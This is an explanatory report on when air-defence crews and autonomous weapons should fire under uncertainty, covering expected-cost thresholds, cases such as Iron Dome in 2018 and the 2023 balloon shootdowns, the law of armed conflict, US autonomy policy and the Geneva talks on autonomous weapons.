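The slope of this curve never exceeds c, so no reading from the first sensor can multiply the odds that a target is an enemy by more than 100. If there are 4,000 friends for each enemy, and firing on a friend is as bad as failing to fire on an enemy, no threshold is strict enough to justify firing on that sensor's evidence alone. Real sensors may sometimes give stronger readings than the formula allows, but a crew should not assume that a suitable threshold always exists.

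Weiner and Rocklin point out that more accurate measurements narrow the two curves but can't remove the spread caused by natural variation among the objects. If a few harmless objects have the same measured properties as warheads, even a perfect sensor can't distinguish them from warheads.

### Iron Dome, March 2018

In early 2018, Israel's army changed the sensitivity of Iron Dome, a system already in service that uses radar and interceptor missiles to protect towns from short-range rockets. The change led to more false alarms. Late on Sunday 25 March, the system mistook machine-gun fire from Gaza for rockets heading towards the community of Zikim and launched a salvo of interceptors, although nobody had fired a rocket.

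After Iron Dome launched interceptors at machine-gun fire, the head of Israel's air defences, Brigadier General Zvika Haimovich, said there had been neither a human nor a technical error (Ahronheim, *IDF says Iron Dome launch in response to gunfire not a malfunction*, 2018). The army had made the system more sensitive because of demonstrations planned in Gaza, and the crew had five seconds to decide. Ahronheim and Arab News (*Israeli interceptors deployed against machine gun fire, not rockets*, 2018) both report 10 interceptors, while Gross (*$1 million worth of Iron Dome missiles fired at nothing*) reports about 20. At roughly $50,000 each, the interceptors cost between $500,000 and $1 million in total.

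Haimovich had a point, because a system set to respond to weak evidence will sometimes fire at nothing without malfunctioning. The setting may also have been reasonable. If a rocket that gets through does $5 million of harm on average, and a wasted interceptor costs $50,000, then under the cost rule the system should fire at anything with more than about a 1 per cent chance of being a rocket. Iron Dome already accounted for the harm from holding fire in another way, since it calculates where a rocket will land and does not fire at those heading for open ground.

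But a false launch costs more than the missile. Sirens sent thousands of people into shelters, and Gross noted that repeated false alarms could make residents less likely to take the next one seriously. Israeli tanks then shelled two Hamas positions. If these effects bring the cost of a false launch to $500,000, the threshold rises to 9 per cent.

The planned demonstrations justified a lower threshold only if they made rocket fire more likely. The gunfire that night apparently came from a large Hamas exercise, which puts many more harmless objects in front of the radar and is therefore a reason for a stricter threshold. The army had also seen gunfire trigger the system before. Ynet's *False alarm causes Iron Dome to fire interceptor missile* (2015) reported that in November 2015, after upgrades had made the system highly sensitive, a battery at Ashkelon fired one interceptor in response to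 gunfire inside Gaza. Whether the 2018 setting was right depends on how many real rockets it would have caught that a stricter one would have missed, and one night of false alarms is little evidence about that.

### Waiting for a second look

A crew with more than five seconds has a third option, to gather more evidence. Suppose it is 70 per cent sure that an aircraft is hostile, and that each kind of error counts as a loss of 100. A second look is right 90 per cent of the time, but a hostile aircraft has a 10 per cent chance of striking before the look is complete.

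- **Fire now**
  - Hostile (70%): cost 0
  - Friendly (30%): cost 100
  - *Expected cost: 30*
- **Hold fire**
  - Hostile (70%): cost 100
  - Friendly (30%): cost 0
  - *Expected cost: 70*
- **Look again, then do as the result suggests**
  - Hostile and strikes first (7%): cost 100
  - Hostile, and the look is right (56.7%): cost 0
  - Hostile, but the look is wrong (6.3%): cost 100
  - Friendly, and the look is right (27%): cost 0
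  - Friendly, but the look is wrong (3%): cost 100
  - *Expected cost: 16.3*

The crew's certainty is already well above the 50 per cent threshold for firing, yet looking again nearly halves the expected loss. Looking again remains the best choice until the chance of the aircraft striking first reaches about 32 per cent. The simple rule for setting the threshold therefore applies to a crew that must decide now, and a crew that can wait should be more certain before it fires.

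A second look is worthless if no result would change the decision. If the loss from wrongly holding fire were 900 instead of 100, the crew should fire at anything more than 10 per cent likely to be hostile. Even if a second look suggested a friend, the probability that the target was hostile would still be about 19 per cent, so the crew would fire anyway.

Evidence often arrives over time, and the crew has to decide when to stop collecting it. Atkinson, Kress and Lange (2016), in *When is Information Sufficient for Action*, study a searcher who receives unreliable reports about where a target is hiding. The searcher loses by engaging the wrong place, but also by waiting too long, because the target may carry out its plan or disappear. They treat this as an optimal stopping problem, in which the searcher compares the loss from acting at each moment with the expected loss from waiting for the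 next report.

Waiting can also reduce the harm from a shot, whether it is mistaken or correct. In early February 2023 the US military tracked a Chinese surveillance balloon across the country for days before shooting it down off South Carolina. Officials knew what it was but waited because it was the size of several school buses and could have hurt people on the ground, as President Biden explained in *Remarks by President Biden on the United States Response* (White House, 2023). The delay also gave the military time to study the balloon.

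### Three objects in February 2023

After that balloon, NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, adjusted its radars' "velocity gates" to see smaller, slower objects. These filters normally discard echoes below a certain speed so that slow clutter does not fill the screen. NORAD's commander, General Glen VanHerck, described the change in a briefing (Department of Defense, *Melissa Dalton Assistant Secretary of Defense for Homeland Defense and Hemispheric Affairs*, 2023). His deputy told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the change risked more false contacts, such as birds or windblown dust, and had probably made it possible to detect the objects that followed, according to openparliament.ca.

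US fighters shot down three of those objects, over Alaska on 10 February, the Yukon on 11 February and Lake Huron on 12 February (House of Commons Standing Committee on National Defence, *NDDN Committee Meeting*, 2023). On 16 February Biden said that they were most likely balloons belonging to companies, hobbyists or researchers, and that there was no evidence of a sudden increase in the number of objects in the sky.

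Later evidence supports him. In May 2026 the Pentagon released infrared video of the Lake Huron engagement, in which the object looks and bursts like a balloon, as Trevithick (2026) reported in *We Finally See The Mysterious Object Shot Down By F-16s*. Sean Kirkpatrick, former head of the Pentagon office that investigates unidentified objects, has said that all three were balloons. Canadian police found debris on the lake's shore, including a module from a company that sells weather-monitoring equipment, but were unsure whether it came from the object, according to CTV News' *Police in Canada collected wreckage after object shot down over Lake Huron*.

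The new filter settings explain why NORAD saw the objects, but not why the fighters fired. Lowering the threshold for reporting an object does not require lowering the threshold for engaging it. VanHerck said that fighters had investigated unexplained tracks in earlier years, some of which may have been birds or weather. He believed that NORAD had never before fired on an airborne object over the United States. He judged that none of the three objects was a military threat and saw no hostile act or intent.

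Officials said they fired because the objects were flying at heights where they might endanger airliners and because nobody could rule out that they were spying. If the danger to airliners was reason enough, it didn't matter who owned the balloons, and the engagements were not clearly wrongful. If the aim was to stop spying, all three were probably false positives. In either case, a mistake would have done fairly little harm, since the military cleared the airspace and told the pilots to check for boats and aircraft below. Copp (2023) reported in *1st missile strike at aerial object over Lake Huron missed, Milley says* that the first missile fired over the lake missed and "landed harmlessly" in the water.

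The crews looked at the objects before they fired, but their aircraft were poorly suited to it. The objects drifted at the speed of the wind while the jets flew past at hundreds of miles an hour. VanHerck was reluctant to pass on the pilots' descriptions. One pilot over Lake Huron first said he "wouldn't really call it a balloon", and a pilot later decided to call it one. A look that is right only half the time doesn't help the crew decide, however long they can wait. Biden ordered "sharper rules" for deciding which objects require action, and a better inventory of uncrewed objects in US airspace. The inventory could help more than another pass by a jet, because matching an object to a known research balloon would identify it.

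### Firing, assessing and firing again

A crew that decides to fire must also decide how many shots to take. It can launch several weapons at once, or launch one, check the result and fire again only if the target survives. Military analysts call the second method shoot-look-shoot.

Suppose each interceptor has a 70 per cent chance of destroying its target. A salvo of two leaves a 9 per cent chance that the target gets through. With perfect assessment, shoot-look-shoot, in which the crew fires a second interceptor only if the first misses, leaves the same 9 per cent chance but uses 1.3 interceptors on average. If the crew mistakes one miss in ten for a kill, the chance of the target getting through rises to about 11 per cent. Weiner and Rocklin say a defender should prefer the salvo when time is short.

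If a crew fires on a friendly aircraft and hits it, checking the target afterwards is too late. If the shot misses, the crew can still notice its mistake before firing again, but only if it uses the pause to check what the object is. If it checks only whether the object is still flying, it will fire at the same friendly aircraft again.

A system can also use the results of earlier shots to decide when to stop. Keevers's *Naval Gunfire Support Under Uncertainty* models a ship that fires at a target without knowing how likely it is to hit. Each miss lowers the estimated chance of a hit, and the ship should continue only while the expected gain from the next shot exceeds its cost. If every hit probability seems equally likely at first, and destroying the target is worth five times the cost of a shot, the ship should stop after three misses in a row. If it instead kept firing until it hit, its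 expected cost would be infinite. Keevers also finds that a ship facing several similar targets should persist longer against the first, because what it learns will help against the rest.

### Objections to the rule

Someone has to supply the base rate, and in a new conflict it is often a guess. The guess matters less when the evidence is very strong or very weak. Suppose analysts can say only that between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 unknown objects are hostile. If wrongly firing and wrongly holding fire are equally bad, the required likelihood ratio is between 99 and 9,999. A ratio of 20 is too low under any of these estimates, and a ratio of 50,000 is high enough under all of them. Between the two limits, the decision to fire depends on the guess, so the crew has a strong reason to look again if it can. Keevers found a similar pattern in the ship model, where simpler strategies did well when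 the initial estimate was precise but failed when it was vague or close to the point where the decision changes.

Putting every harm on one scale is harder to defend. A commander who sets C_FP and C_FN, the weights for a false positive and a false negative, may be weighing the lives of their own soldiers against those of foreign airline passengers, who have no say in the ratio and get none of the protection. Two honest commanders could choose very different numbers, and the arithmetic cannot show that either is wrong. It can also hide the choice, because a crew that sees "threshold: 10 per cent" on a screen cannot tell whose lives were given less weight.

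The rule can also permit killings that the law forbids. If C_FN is large enough, it permits firing at an object that is almost certainly a civilian aircraft. Legal limits on attacks must therefore come before the calculation, which can be used only to choose among the options those limits allow.

Defenders of the rule reply that nobody can avoid the trade by leaving it unstated. Any fixed threshold p* gives the same decisions as treating a wrongful engagement as p* / (1 − p*) times as bad as wrongly holding fire. A crew told to fire when it is 95 per cent sure behaves as if a wrongful engagement were 19 times as bad, whether or not anyone chose that number. A limit on errors also implies a ratio. In their model of munitions that search for their own targets, Kish and colleagues maximise the chance of attacking a real target while capping the chance of attacking a false one, without assigning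 weights to the two errors.

A cap on the false-positive rate implies a ratio between the harm of a wrongful engagement and the harm of a miss. That ratio changes with the share of objects that are targets, so it can shift without anyone noticing. If the sensor with c = 100 is limited to a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the system acts when the evidence favours a target by about 25 to 1. When half of all objects are targets, this implies that a wrongful engagement is 25 times as bad as a miss. With 100 non-targets for each target, the same cap implies that a miss is four times as bad as a wrongful engagement.

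This reply gives a convincing reason to calculate the implied ratio and let others challenge it. It does not show that the ratio is acceptable, or that everyone who sets a threshold is assigning relative values to lives. A commander who refuses to fire below 95 per cent confidence because of a duty to the people in the aircraft will make the same decisions as one who judges a mistaken shot to be 19 times as bad as failing to fire at a real threat, until someone offers a reason to change that ratio.

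## What do law and rules of engagement require before firing?

Crews seldom choose their own threshold for firing. The law of armed conflict limits what anyone may attack, and commanders issue rules of engagement within those limits. The rules can be stricter than the law, for example to protect friendly aircraft, but they cannot authorise a shot that the law forbids. Both normally specify what the crew must establish about an object and what to do if it can't, rather than a probability threshold.

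### Conduct and status

The US military's standing rules of engagement, whose public parts date from 2005, let a unit fire on an object because of what it does or what it is. A unit may respond to a hostile act, which is an attack or other use of force against US forces or the people and property they protect. It may also respond to hostile intent, which is the threat of imminent force. Once a senior authority has declared an enemy force hostile, units may attack its members regardless of what those members are doing.

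Attacking a target based on its status requires knowing who the target is. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US ground troops carried a card that required positive identification before firing. The card defined this as "reasonable certainty" that the target was a legitimate military target, without specifying how much certainty was reasonable. A soldier who lacked that certainty had to ask the next commander up.

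Hostile intent is hard to judge when nobody is aboard the aircraft. A pilot can answer a radio call or turn away after a warning, but an attack drone and a lost survey drone may both keep flying straight. The defending crew must infer intent from course, speed and location, which are often the same data the software used to classify the object. If the classification is wrong, the inference about intent will probably be wrong too.

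A higher authority can also order forces to fire when neither test is met, as US and Canadian leaders did with the three objects shot down in February 2023.

### One track, three orders

Air-defence commanders control firing through a standing order called the weapons control status. Suppose a radar shows an aircraft flying towards a battery. The aircraft does not answer the IFF query, matches no known flight plan and has not attacked anything.

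| Order | What the crew must establish | What it may do about this track |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons hold | The object is attacking the unit or about to, or a commander has ordered the shot | Hold fire unless the approach itself shows an imminent attack |
| Weapons tight | The object is hostile, on the criteria in force | Fire only if the track meets those criteria |
| Weapons free | No evidence identifies the object as friendly | Fire |

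Under "weapons tight", a crew needs evidence that an aircraft is an enemy before firing, whereas under "weapons free" it may fire at any aircraft not identified as friendly. If friendly aircraft had failed to answer an IFF query on 1 sortie in 20, IFF would have left about 2,050 of the 41,000 coalition sorties over Iraq in 2003 unidentified. Under "weapons free", any battery in range could have fired at those aircraft unless something else showed that they were friendly.

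Commanders therefore normally reserve "weapons free" for places and times where they expect few or no friendly aircraft. Closing a block of airspace raises the share of unknown tracks that are hostile, which can make a permissive order reasonable. But the order does not change the law, and an airliner that strays into the block is still civilian even if nobody has recognised it as friendly.

All three orders leave the crew free to defend itself, so the software's label strongly affects whether the crew believes it may fire. In the Tornado case, the software misclassified the aircraft as a missile, which gave the Patriot crew grounds to fire in self-defence. If it had labelled the track as an aircraft, the restrictions on engaging aircraft would have applied.

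### What the law requires

The main treaty is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. Most states have joined it, but the United States, Israel and Türkiye have not. Customary law, the unwritten rules that states accept as binding, still applies to them and includes much of the treaty's content.

The Protocol defines an attack as violence against the adversary "whether in offence or in defence", so firing an interceptor can count as one. Four articles matter most here:

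- Article 48 sets out distinction, the duty to direct operations only against military objectives.
- Article 50 requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt.
- Article 52 limits attacks on objects to those that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage. If an object normally has a civilian use, such as a house or a school, the attacker must presume in case of doubt that it has no military one.
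- Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that it is not.

These articles apply to air warfare that may affect civilians on land, including a missile fired over a town. For operations at sea or in the air, Article 57 separately requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses, a standard the official commentary on the Protocol describes as slightly less demanding than all feasible precautions.

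The articles give friendly forces little protection. Shooting down a friendly F-15E by mistake does not in itself breach the duty to spare civilians, because the F-15E is a military aircraft. Protection from friendly fire comes almost entirely from rules of engagement, equipment and training. The law also does not forbid wasting a missile on a decoy, unless the shot endangers civilians.

### How much doubt is too much

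States accept that some doubt about a target will remain, but disagree about how much is acceptable. If any doubt were enough to protect an object, nobody could lawfully fire at a radar track.

When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it stated that the presumption about persons applies only if "substantial doubt" remains after a commander has assessed the available information. It added that the presumption does not override the commander's duty to protect the troops. France made a similar reservation about troop safety. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual went further and denied that customary law contained any such presumption. A 2023 revision reversed much of that position, and commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how strong that information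 must be, and no government has published a required percentage of certainty.

The presumption about objects is also hard to apply to a radar track. It clearly covers a known airliner suspected of military use, but when a track is unidentified, the crew does not know whether the object normally has a civilian use. The presumption is even harder to apply to a small quadcopter, because hobbyists and armies fly the same models. The duty to verify still applies in these cases, and in practice it protects an unknown aircraft more than the presumption does.

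### What is feasible in five seconds

A 1980 protocol on incendiary weapons defines feasible precautions as those that are practicable or practically possible given all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Many states read "feasible" in Additional Protocol I the same way. The time available therefore affects which precautions are feasible. A crew with ten minutes can check a flight plan, call air traffic controllers and send a fighter to look, but the Iron Dome crew of March 2018 had five seconds, when hardly any of these checks were possible.

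The duty to verify a target still applies when warning time is short, but most of the work has to be done earlier. The people who position a battery can obtain flight plans, close the airspace, set the criteria for a hostile track and test the software against local traffic. They can also restrict the automatic mode to objects that fly like ballistic missiles. Article 57 applies to those who plan an attack as well as those who decide on it, so these steps are part of verification.

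Early checks matter more as autonomy increases. The person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). That person can verify only the kind of target and the conditions in which the weapon will operate. Anyone supervising the weapon afterwards must still stop an attack that is plainly going wrong, if there is time.

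Under this reading, a state that buys poor sensors or omits a data link leaves its crews with fewer feasible checks, and Additional Protocol I does not clearly oblige it to buy better equipment. Article 36 requires a legal review of new weapons, which gives governments a chance to notice the problem, but each state reviews its own weapons.

### Honest and reasonable mistakes

Courts judge a decision to attack on the information available at the time. The best-known precedent comes from the trial of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who devastated northern Norway in 1944 because he expected a Soviet advance that never came. A US military tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge in 1948. It found that he may have misjudged the military need, but that the situation as it appeared to him could justify honestly concluding that it existed.

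An attacker's honest belief that a target is military may not be enough to make an attack lawful. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held, in a case about the siege of Sarajevo, that nobody may attack an object unless it is reasonable, in the attacker's circumstances, to believe it is military. To convict someone of a war crime, however, prosecutors usually have to prove intent, though some courts accept recklessness. A crew that carelessly kills civilians may therefore have broken the duty to verify without committing an international war crime, but its own military can still punish it. Lawyers disagree about whether a state is responsible for a breach when its soldiers' mistake was reasonable.

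Software holds no beliefs that could be honest or reasonable, so a court has to consider what the people who relied on it believed. If they knew that the software often mislabelled aircraft and switched it on under a busy air route anyway, they would struggle to call the result an honest mistake.

### When there is no war

In peacetime, an unidentified drone is usually a police matter, as it was at Danish airports in 2025. Nobody has declared a force hostile, so the authorities need a reason to act against that particular aircraft.

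International human rights law permits force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, contrasts this standard with that law in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Destroying an empty drone kills nobody aboard, so the main concerns are the people underneath and the chance that the object is really a crewed aircraft. Since 1998 the international convention on civil aviation has expressly required states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight, while preserving their right of self-defence under the UN Charter.

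Firing may be unlawful even when the target has been identified with certainty. In 2006 Germany's constitutional court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner before it hit its target. The judges held that the state may not treat innocent passengers as mere objects in order to save others. German law therefore forbids the state from deciding such a case by weighing the passengers against a larger number of people on the ground.

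In the United States, destroying an aircraft is a federal crime and a drone counts as an aircraft, so agencies need specific authority to shoot one down. Section 130i of title 10 of the US Code gives the armed forces that authority around certain protected sites and assets. A Pentagon memorandum has since told officials to treat delay in approving counter-drone equipment as an operational risk and to complete most legal reviews within 10 days. It did not change the rules for using the equipment, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*.

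### US policy on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and updated in 2023, requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot. The appropriate level varies with the weapon and the mission. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) explains that a counter-drone system under heavy attack may need less human input at the moment of firing than an attack drone over a city.

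The directive also requires realistic testing and legal review. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get an operator's input before continuing. Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior Pentagon officials before development and again before fielding.

Some defensive systems are exempt from that senior approval. An operator must supervise them, they must target equipment rather than people, and they must be defending a crewed base or vehicle, or a deployed drone, against attacks that leave little time to respond or come in overwhelming numbers. The Phalanx gun is this sort of weapon. But restricting a system to equipment doesn't protect people if it misidentifies its target, and a weapon authorised to fire at missiles could kill a pilot if it mistakes a crewed jet for a missile.

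In early June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*. No revised directive appears to have become public since that period ended in early September, and Lundgren and Wood were still using the 2023 definition in November.

The Pentagon may have changed the policy in April, when it approved a new targeting doctrine without disclosing it publicly. The doctrine describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would move humans from in the loop to on the loop. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The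 official was describing current systems, so both accounts can be true.

In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, fell out over who should set such limits. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said fully autonomous weapons might eventually prove critical to national defence, but current AI models were not reliable enough for them and would put troops and civilians at risk. The Pentagon insisted on access for any lawful use. Its officials said they did not want weapons that operate without human involvement, but that no company should dictate how the military makes operational decisions. The Pentagon then reached an agreement with OpenAI that referred to existing policy on human control, according to the Lieber Institute. It also blacklisted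 Anthropic, and a US appeals court upheld that decision, according to a headline beside C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any of them can block a proposal. They broadly agree that the existing law of war applies to these weapons, and the UN General Assembly has affirmed that nobody may use a weapon that cannot comply with that law. States disagree about whether new rules are needed and whether those rules should be binding.

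In early September 2026 the treaty's expert group agreed on a non-binding set of elements for a possible future instrument. The definition in it depends on what a weapon can do, regardless of what its designers intended. According to a UN transcript, the chair also said for the record that a weapon still meets the definition if people choose only a class of targets and the system picks the individual objects within it. An air-defence battery in automatic mode works in much the same way.

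The text calls for "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the law. Earlier drafts had "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In the new wording, "human" modifies only "judgment", which could suggest that a machine may exercise the control. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the change because other parts of the text make clear that humans exercise the control.

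The United States had rejected the term "human control" in March and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. The Lieber Institute reported that the United States argued that existing law does not require human control as such and that a fixed standard could restrict legitimate weapons. Russia had objected a year earlier that the draft phrase was subjective and open to different interpretations, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. Türkiye accepted the final text on the understanding that it sets no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control of a weapon.

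Other states and organisations objected that the text had become too weak. In August the ICRC had urged states to keep a requirement that a weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions be adequately predictable and reliable, with testing in realistic and varied conditions. The final version dropped the references to predictability and reliability after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). According to the chair's summary in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the text still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. The change considerably weakens protection against wrongful engagements, because a system that often mistakes airliners for missiles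 could meet this requirement if its operators understood that it does so.

The treaty's review conference in November gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 states wanted a binding treaty, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed one. In October, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a General Assembly committee, where no single state has a veto, as the ICRC pointed out in News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Russia still holds that existing law is sufficient and that each state should choose its own form of human control.

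### Could an error rate satisfy the duty to verify?

Suppose a government shows that its air-defence software mislabels only 1 civilian aircraft in 10,000, and argues that using it therefore satisfies Article 57.

There is a reasonable case for this. The law already tolerates some mistakes, and a measured error rate is better evidence than a tired soldier's sense of being "reasonably certain". Outsiders can check that rate and compare it with human crews' error rate. If the software makes fewer mistakes, insisting on human identification could lead to more civilian deaths. Russia told the Geneva talks that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war, and the General Assembly has accepted that new technologies might help protect civilians in some circumstances.

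But an average can hide a serious fault. If medical helicopters make up 1 per cent of the traffic, software that mislabels 1 in 100 of them and nothing else has an overall error rate of 1 in 10,000. It would meet the government's standard but endanger aircraft that the law specially protects. The rate is also hard to prove. To be 95 per cent confident that it is below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 independent trials without an error, in conditions like those where the weapon will operate. Even at that rate, almost a third of alarms can be false when real missiles are rare, as the Iraq figures showed.

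A low average error rate also does not excuse a crew that ignored an available check, because Article 57 requires everything feasible to verify the target in each attack. The Lieber Institute describes this problem with Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as potential targets, with an error rate of 10 per cent. Officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike. Israel's military has denied using AI to identify militants and has described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the reports are right, the officers could expect about 1,000 mistakes in every 10,000 names, but they could not know from the error rate which names were wrong. They needed to check each person, and 20 seconds is very little time to do that.

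The ICRC wants to limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles and warships. A bus is a military objective only while it is used to carry soldiers. It may be civilian again by the time a weapon strikes, and testing how well software recognises buses cannot measure that risk.

An error rate is therefore necessary evidence but rarely sufficient. The case for relying on it is strongest when a missile is seconds away, the airspace is closed to civilian traffic and the tests matched local conditions, because the crew can verify little else in the time left. A crew with a minute to spare and a telephone line to air traffic control is still obliged to call, even if the error rate is the same.

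## What happens when every detection must be engaged?

The simplest rule for an automated weapon is to engage everything its sensors detect. A system that follows this rule never holds fire on a detected target, which is attractive when letting a target through would be disastrous. But it also engages every friend, civilian and decoy its sensors pick up. Even if nobody cared about those wrongful engagements, the rule would often fail, because weapons have a limited number of shots and those fired at the wrong objects can't be used on real targets.

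### One munition, one warhead

Kish and colleagues model a munition that flies over an area searching for a single target among false ones. It carries one warhead and attacks the first object its sensor reports as a target, destroying itself. A false target can be a decoy, a civilian vehicle or anything else the munition should not attack.

The outcome depends on the sensor's detection rate d, its false-positive rate f, and n, the expected number of false targets the munition would pass over if it searched the whole area.

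The false targets lie scattered at random, and the real one is equally likely to be anywhere along the flight path. The munition reaches the real target only if it has not already attacked a false one. If the target lies a fraction s of the way along the path, the chance of getting that far without a false attack is e^(−fns), where e is about 2.718. Averaging over all positions and multiplying by d gives:

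P(attacks the target) = d × (1 − e^(−fn)) / (fn)

The munition attacks nothing if it overlooks the target and makes no false report during the whole flight, which has a probability of (1 − d) × e^(−fn). The remaining probability is that of a false attack:

P(attacks a false target) = 1 − P(attacks the target) − (1 − d) × e^(−fn)

In their example, the expected number of false targets is 25, and the munition has the sensor with c = 100 whose ROC curve appeared earlier. The table shows how the results change as the threshold falls.

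| Setting | Real targets reported (d) | False targets reported (f) | Attacks the target | Attacks a false target | Attacks nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best setting with false attacks capped at 0.2 | 56.3% | 1.3% | 0.483 | 0.200 | 0.317 |
| Best setting without a cap | 72.3% | 2.5% | 0.535 | 0.318 | 0.147 |
| Looser | 90% | 8.3% | 0.381 | 0.607 | 0.013 |
| Very loose | 99% | 50% | 0.080 | 0.920 | almost 0 |
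| Attack everything | 100% | 100% | 0.040 | 0.960 | 0 |

A munition that must engage every detection attacks whichever object it meets first. The real target is one of about 26 objects in random order, so the munition hits it only 4 per cent of the time, compared with 53.5 per cent when it uses the best threshold.

Kish and colleagues found the 53.5 per cent setting by maximising the chance of attacking the real target, with no penalty for hitting a false one. The sensor still rejects more than 97 per cent of false targets at that setting, because attacking one uses up the only warhead. C_FP in the expected-cost rule therefore has to include the value of the lost shot as well as the harm to whatever the shot hits. If C_FP covered only the harm, and the harm were zero, under the rule a crew would fire at anything.

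#### When to stop being selective

The value of saving a warhead falls during the flight because less of the area remains to be searched. The best threshold therefore starts strict and loosens over time. Near the end, the munition should attack anything it detects, since an unused warhead is worth nothing in this model. Rosario (2007), in *Optimal Sensor Threshold Control and the Weapon Operating Characteristic for Autonomous Search*, derives the share of the flight left when this point is reached. It is ln(c/(c − 1))/n, which in this example is 0.04 per cent, or less than one second of a half-hour flight.

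Varying the threshold during the flight improves the chance of hitting the target by at most 3.4 per cent over the best fixed setting, so a planner loses little by keeping the threshold fixed at that setting.

#### What a cap costs

Capping the chance of a false attack at 0.2 prevents more than a third of the false attacks but loses about a tenth of the hits, a worthwhile trade-off for a military worried about attacking a school bus.

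A cap can also reduce the chance of a hit much more sharply. Kish and colleagues consider a target that is almost certainly within 1.5 kilometres of a known point, while the munition searches outwards to 5 kilometres. With the best fixed threshold and no cap, the munition hits the target 61.5 per cent of the time. With a cap of 0.2, that falls to 5.7 per cent. A munition that fails to detect the target near the centre flies on over hundreds of false targets and will almost certainly attack one of them unless its sensor reports almost nothing. Switching the sensor off beyond a certain distance recovers much of the loss, so in this case limiting the search area helps more than making the threshold stricter.

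The model requires an estimate of n. Rosario advises planners who are unsure to overestimate it, because the munition will then be too cautious instead of exceeding the cap. Rosario also reports that computer simulations closely matched the formulas. This confirms the algebra, but it is weaker evidence about a real battlefield, where an enemy may have clustered false targets around the real one.

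### More than one shot

A vehicle that attacks everything it meets does better with more warheads, but it needs many. With 25 false targets expected, it needs 14 warheads to outperform the single munition with a well-chosen threshold. With ten warheads, it reaches the target about 40 per cent of the time.

Kish (2005), in *Establishment of a System Operating Characteristic for Autonomous Wide Area Search Vehicles*, extends the model to any number of warheads. If warheads are unlimited and nobody restricts false attacks, the best policy is to attack every object, which Kish calls impractical because it means attacking every false target as well. If planners cap the chance of hitting any false target at 0.2, Kish's formula gives a vehicle with unlimited warheads a 47.4 per cent chance of hitting the target. This is slightly less than the single munition's 48.3 per cent, because a vehicle that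 survives its first attack can make a mistake later.

#### An attacker who can wait

In those models the target stays where it is. *A Duel Involving False Targets* (Sweat, 1969) instead models an attacker who chooses when to strike. The defender starts with a fixed number of weapons and keeps meeting false targets, some of which look real. The attacker must strike before a deadline, knows how many weapons the defender has left, and can change the time of the attack as that number falls.

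Suppose a ship has three missiles and must fire one at every alarm. False alarms come at random, with an average of five before the deadline. An attacker who strikes at a random moment has a 43 per cent chance of finding the ship out of missiles. One who waits for the missiles to run out has an 88 per cent chance of getting that opportunity before the deadline.

| Missiles | False alarms expected | Chance that the magazine is empty by the deadline |
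|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 88% |
| 6 | 5 | 38% |
| 3 | 1 | 8% |

Doubling the number of missiles helps, but filtering out four in five false alarms helps much more.

In Sweat's model, the defender may also hold fire, which makes the problem harder for both sides. The defender has to weigh the protection a shot gives now against the protection it could give later. The attacker could wait for the weapons to run out if the defender fired at every alarm, but would have no reason to wait if the defender ignored them all. Sweat derives equations for the defender's chance of survival at each moment for each number of weapons left, and uses them to find each side's best strategy.

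The model assumes that the attacker can count the remaining weapons, but a real attacker often has to guess, which makes waiting less valuable. A sequel, Sweat's *A duel complicated by false targets and uncertainty as to opponent type* (1972), also makes the defender uncertain about which of two kinds of attacker is coming. However, an attacker who can send decoys does not have to wait for false alarms to happen by chance.

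### Four cases of near-automatic fire

#### Landmines

An anti-personnel mine resembles the munition that attacks everything. It has one charge, which goes off when the first person steps on it. Weight alone triggers it, and soldiers, farmers and most children are heavy enough. An anti-vehicle mine needs a heavier load, so people on foot don't set it off, but both tanks and buses do.

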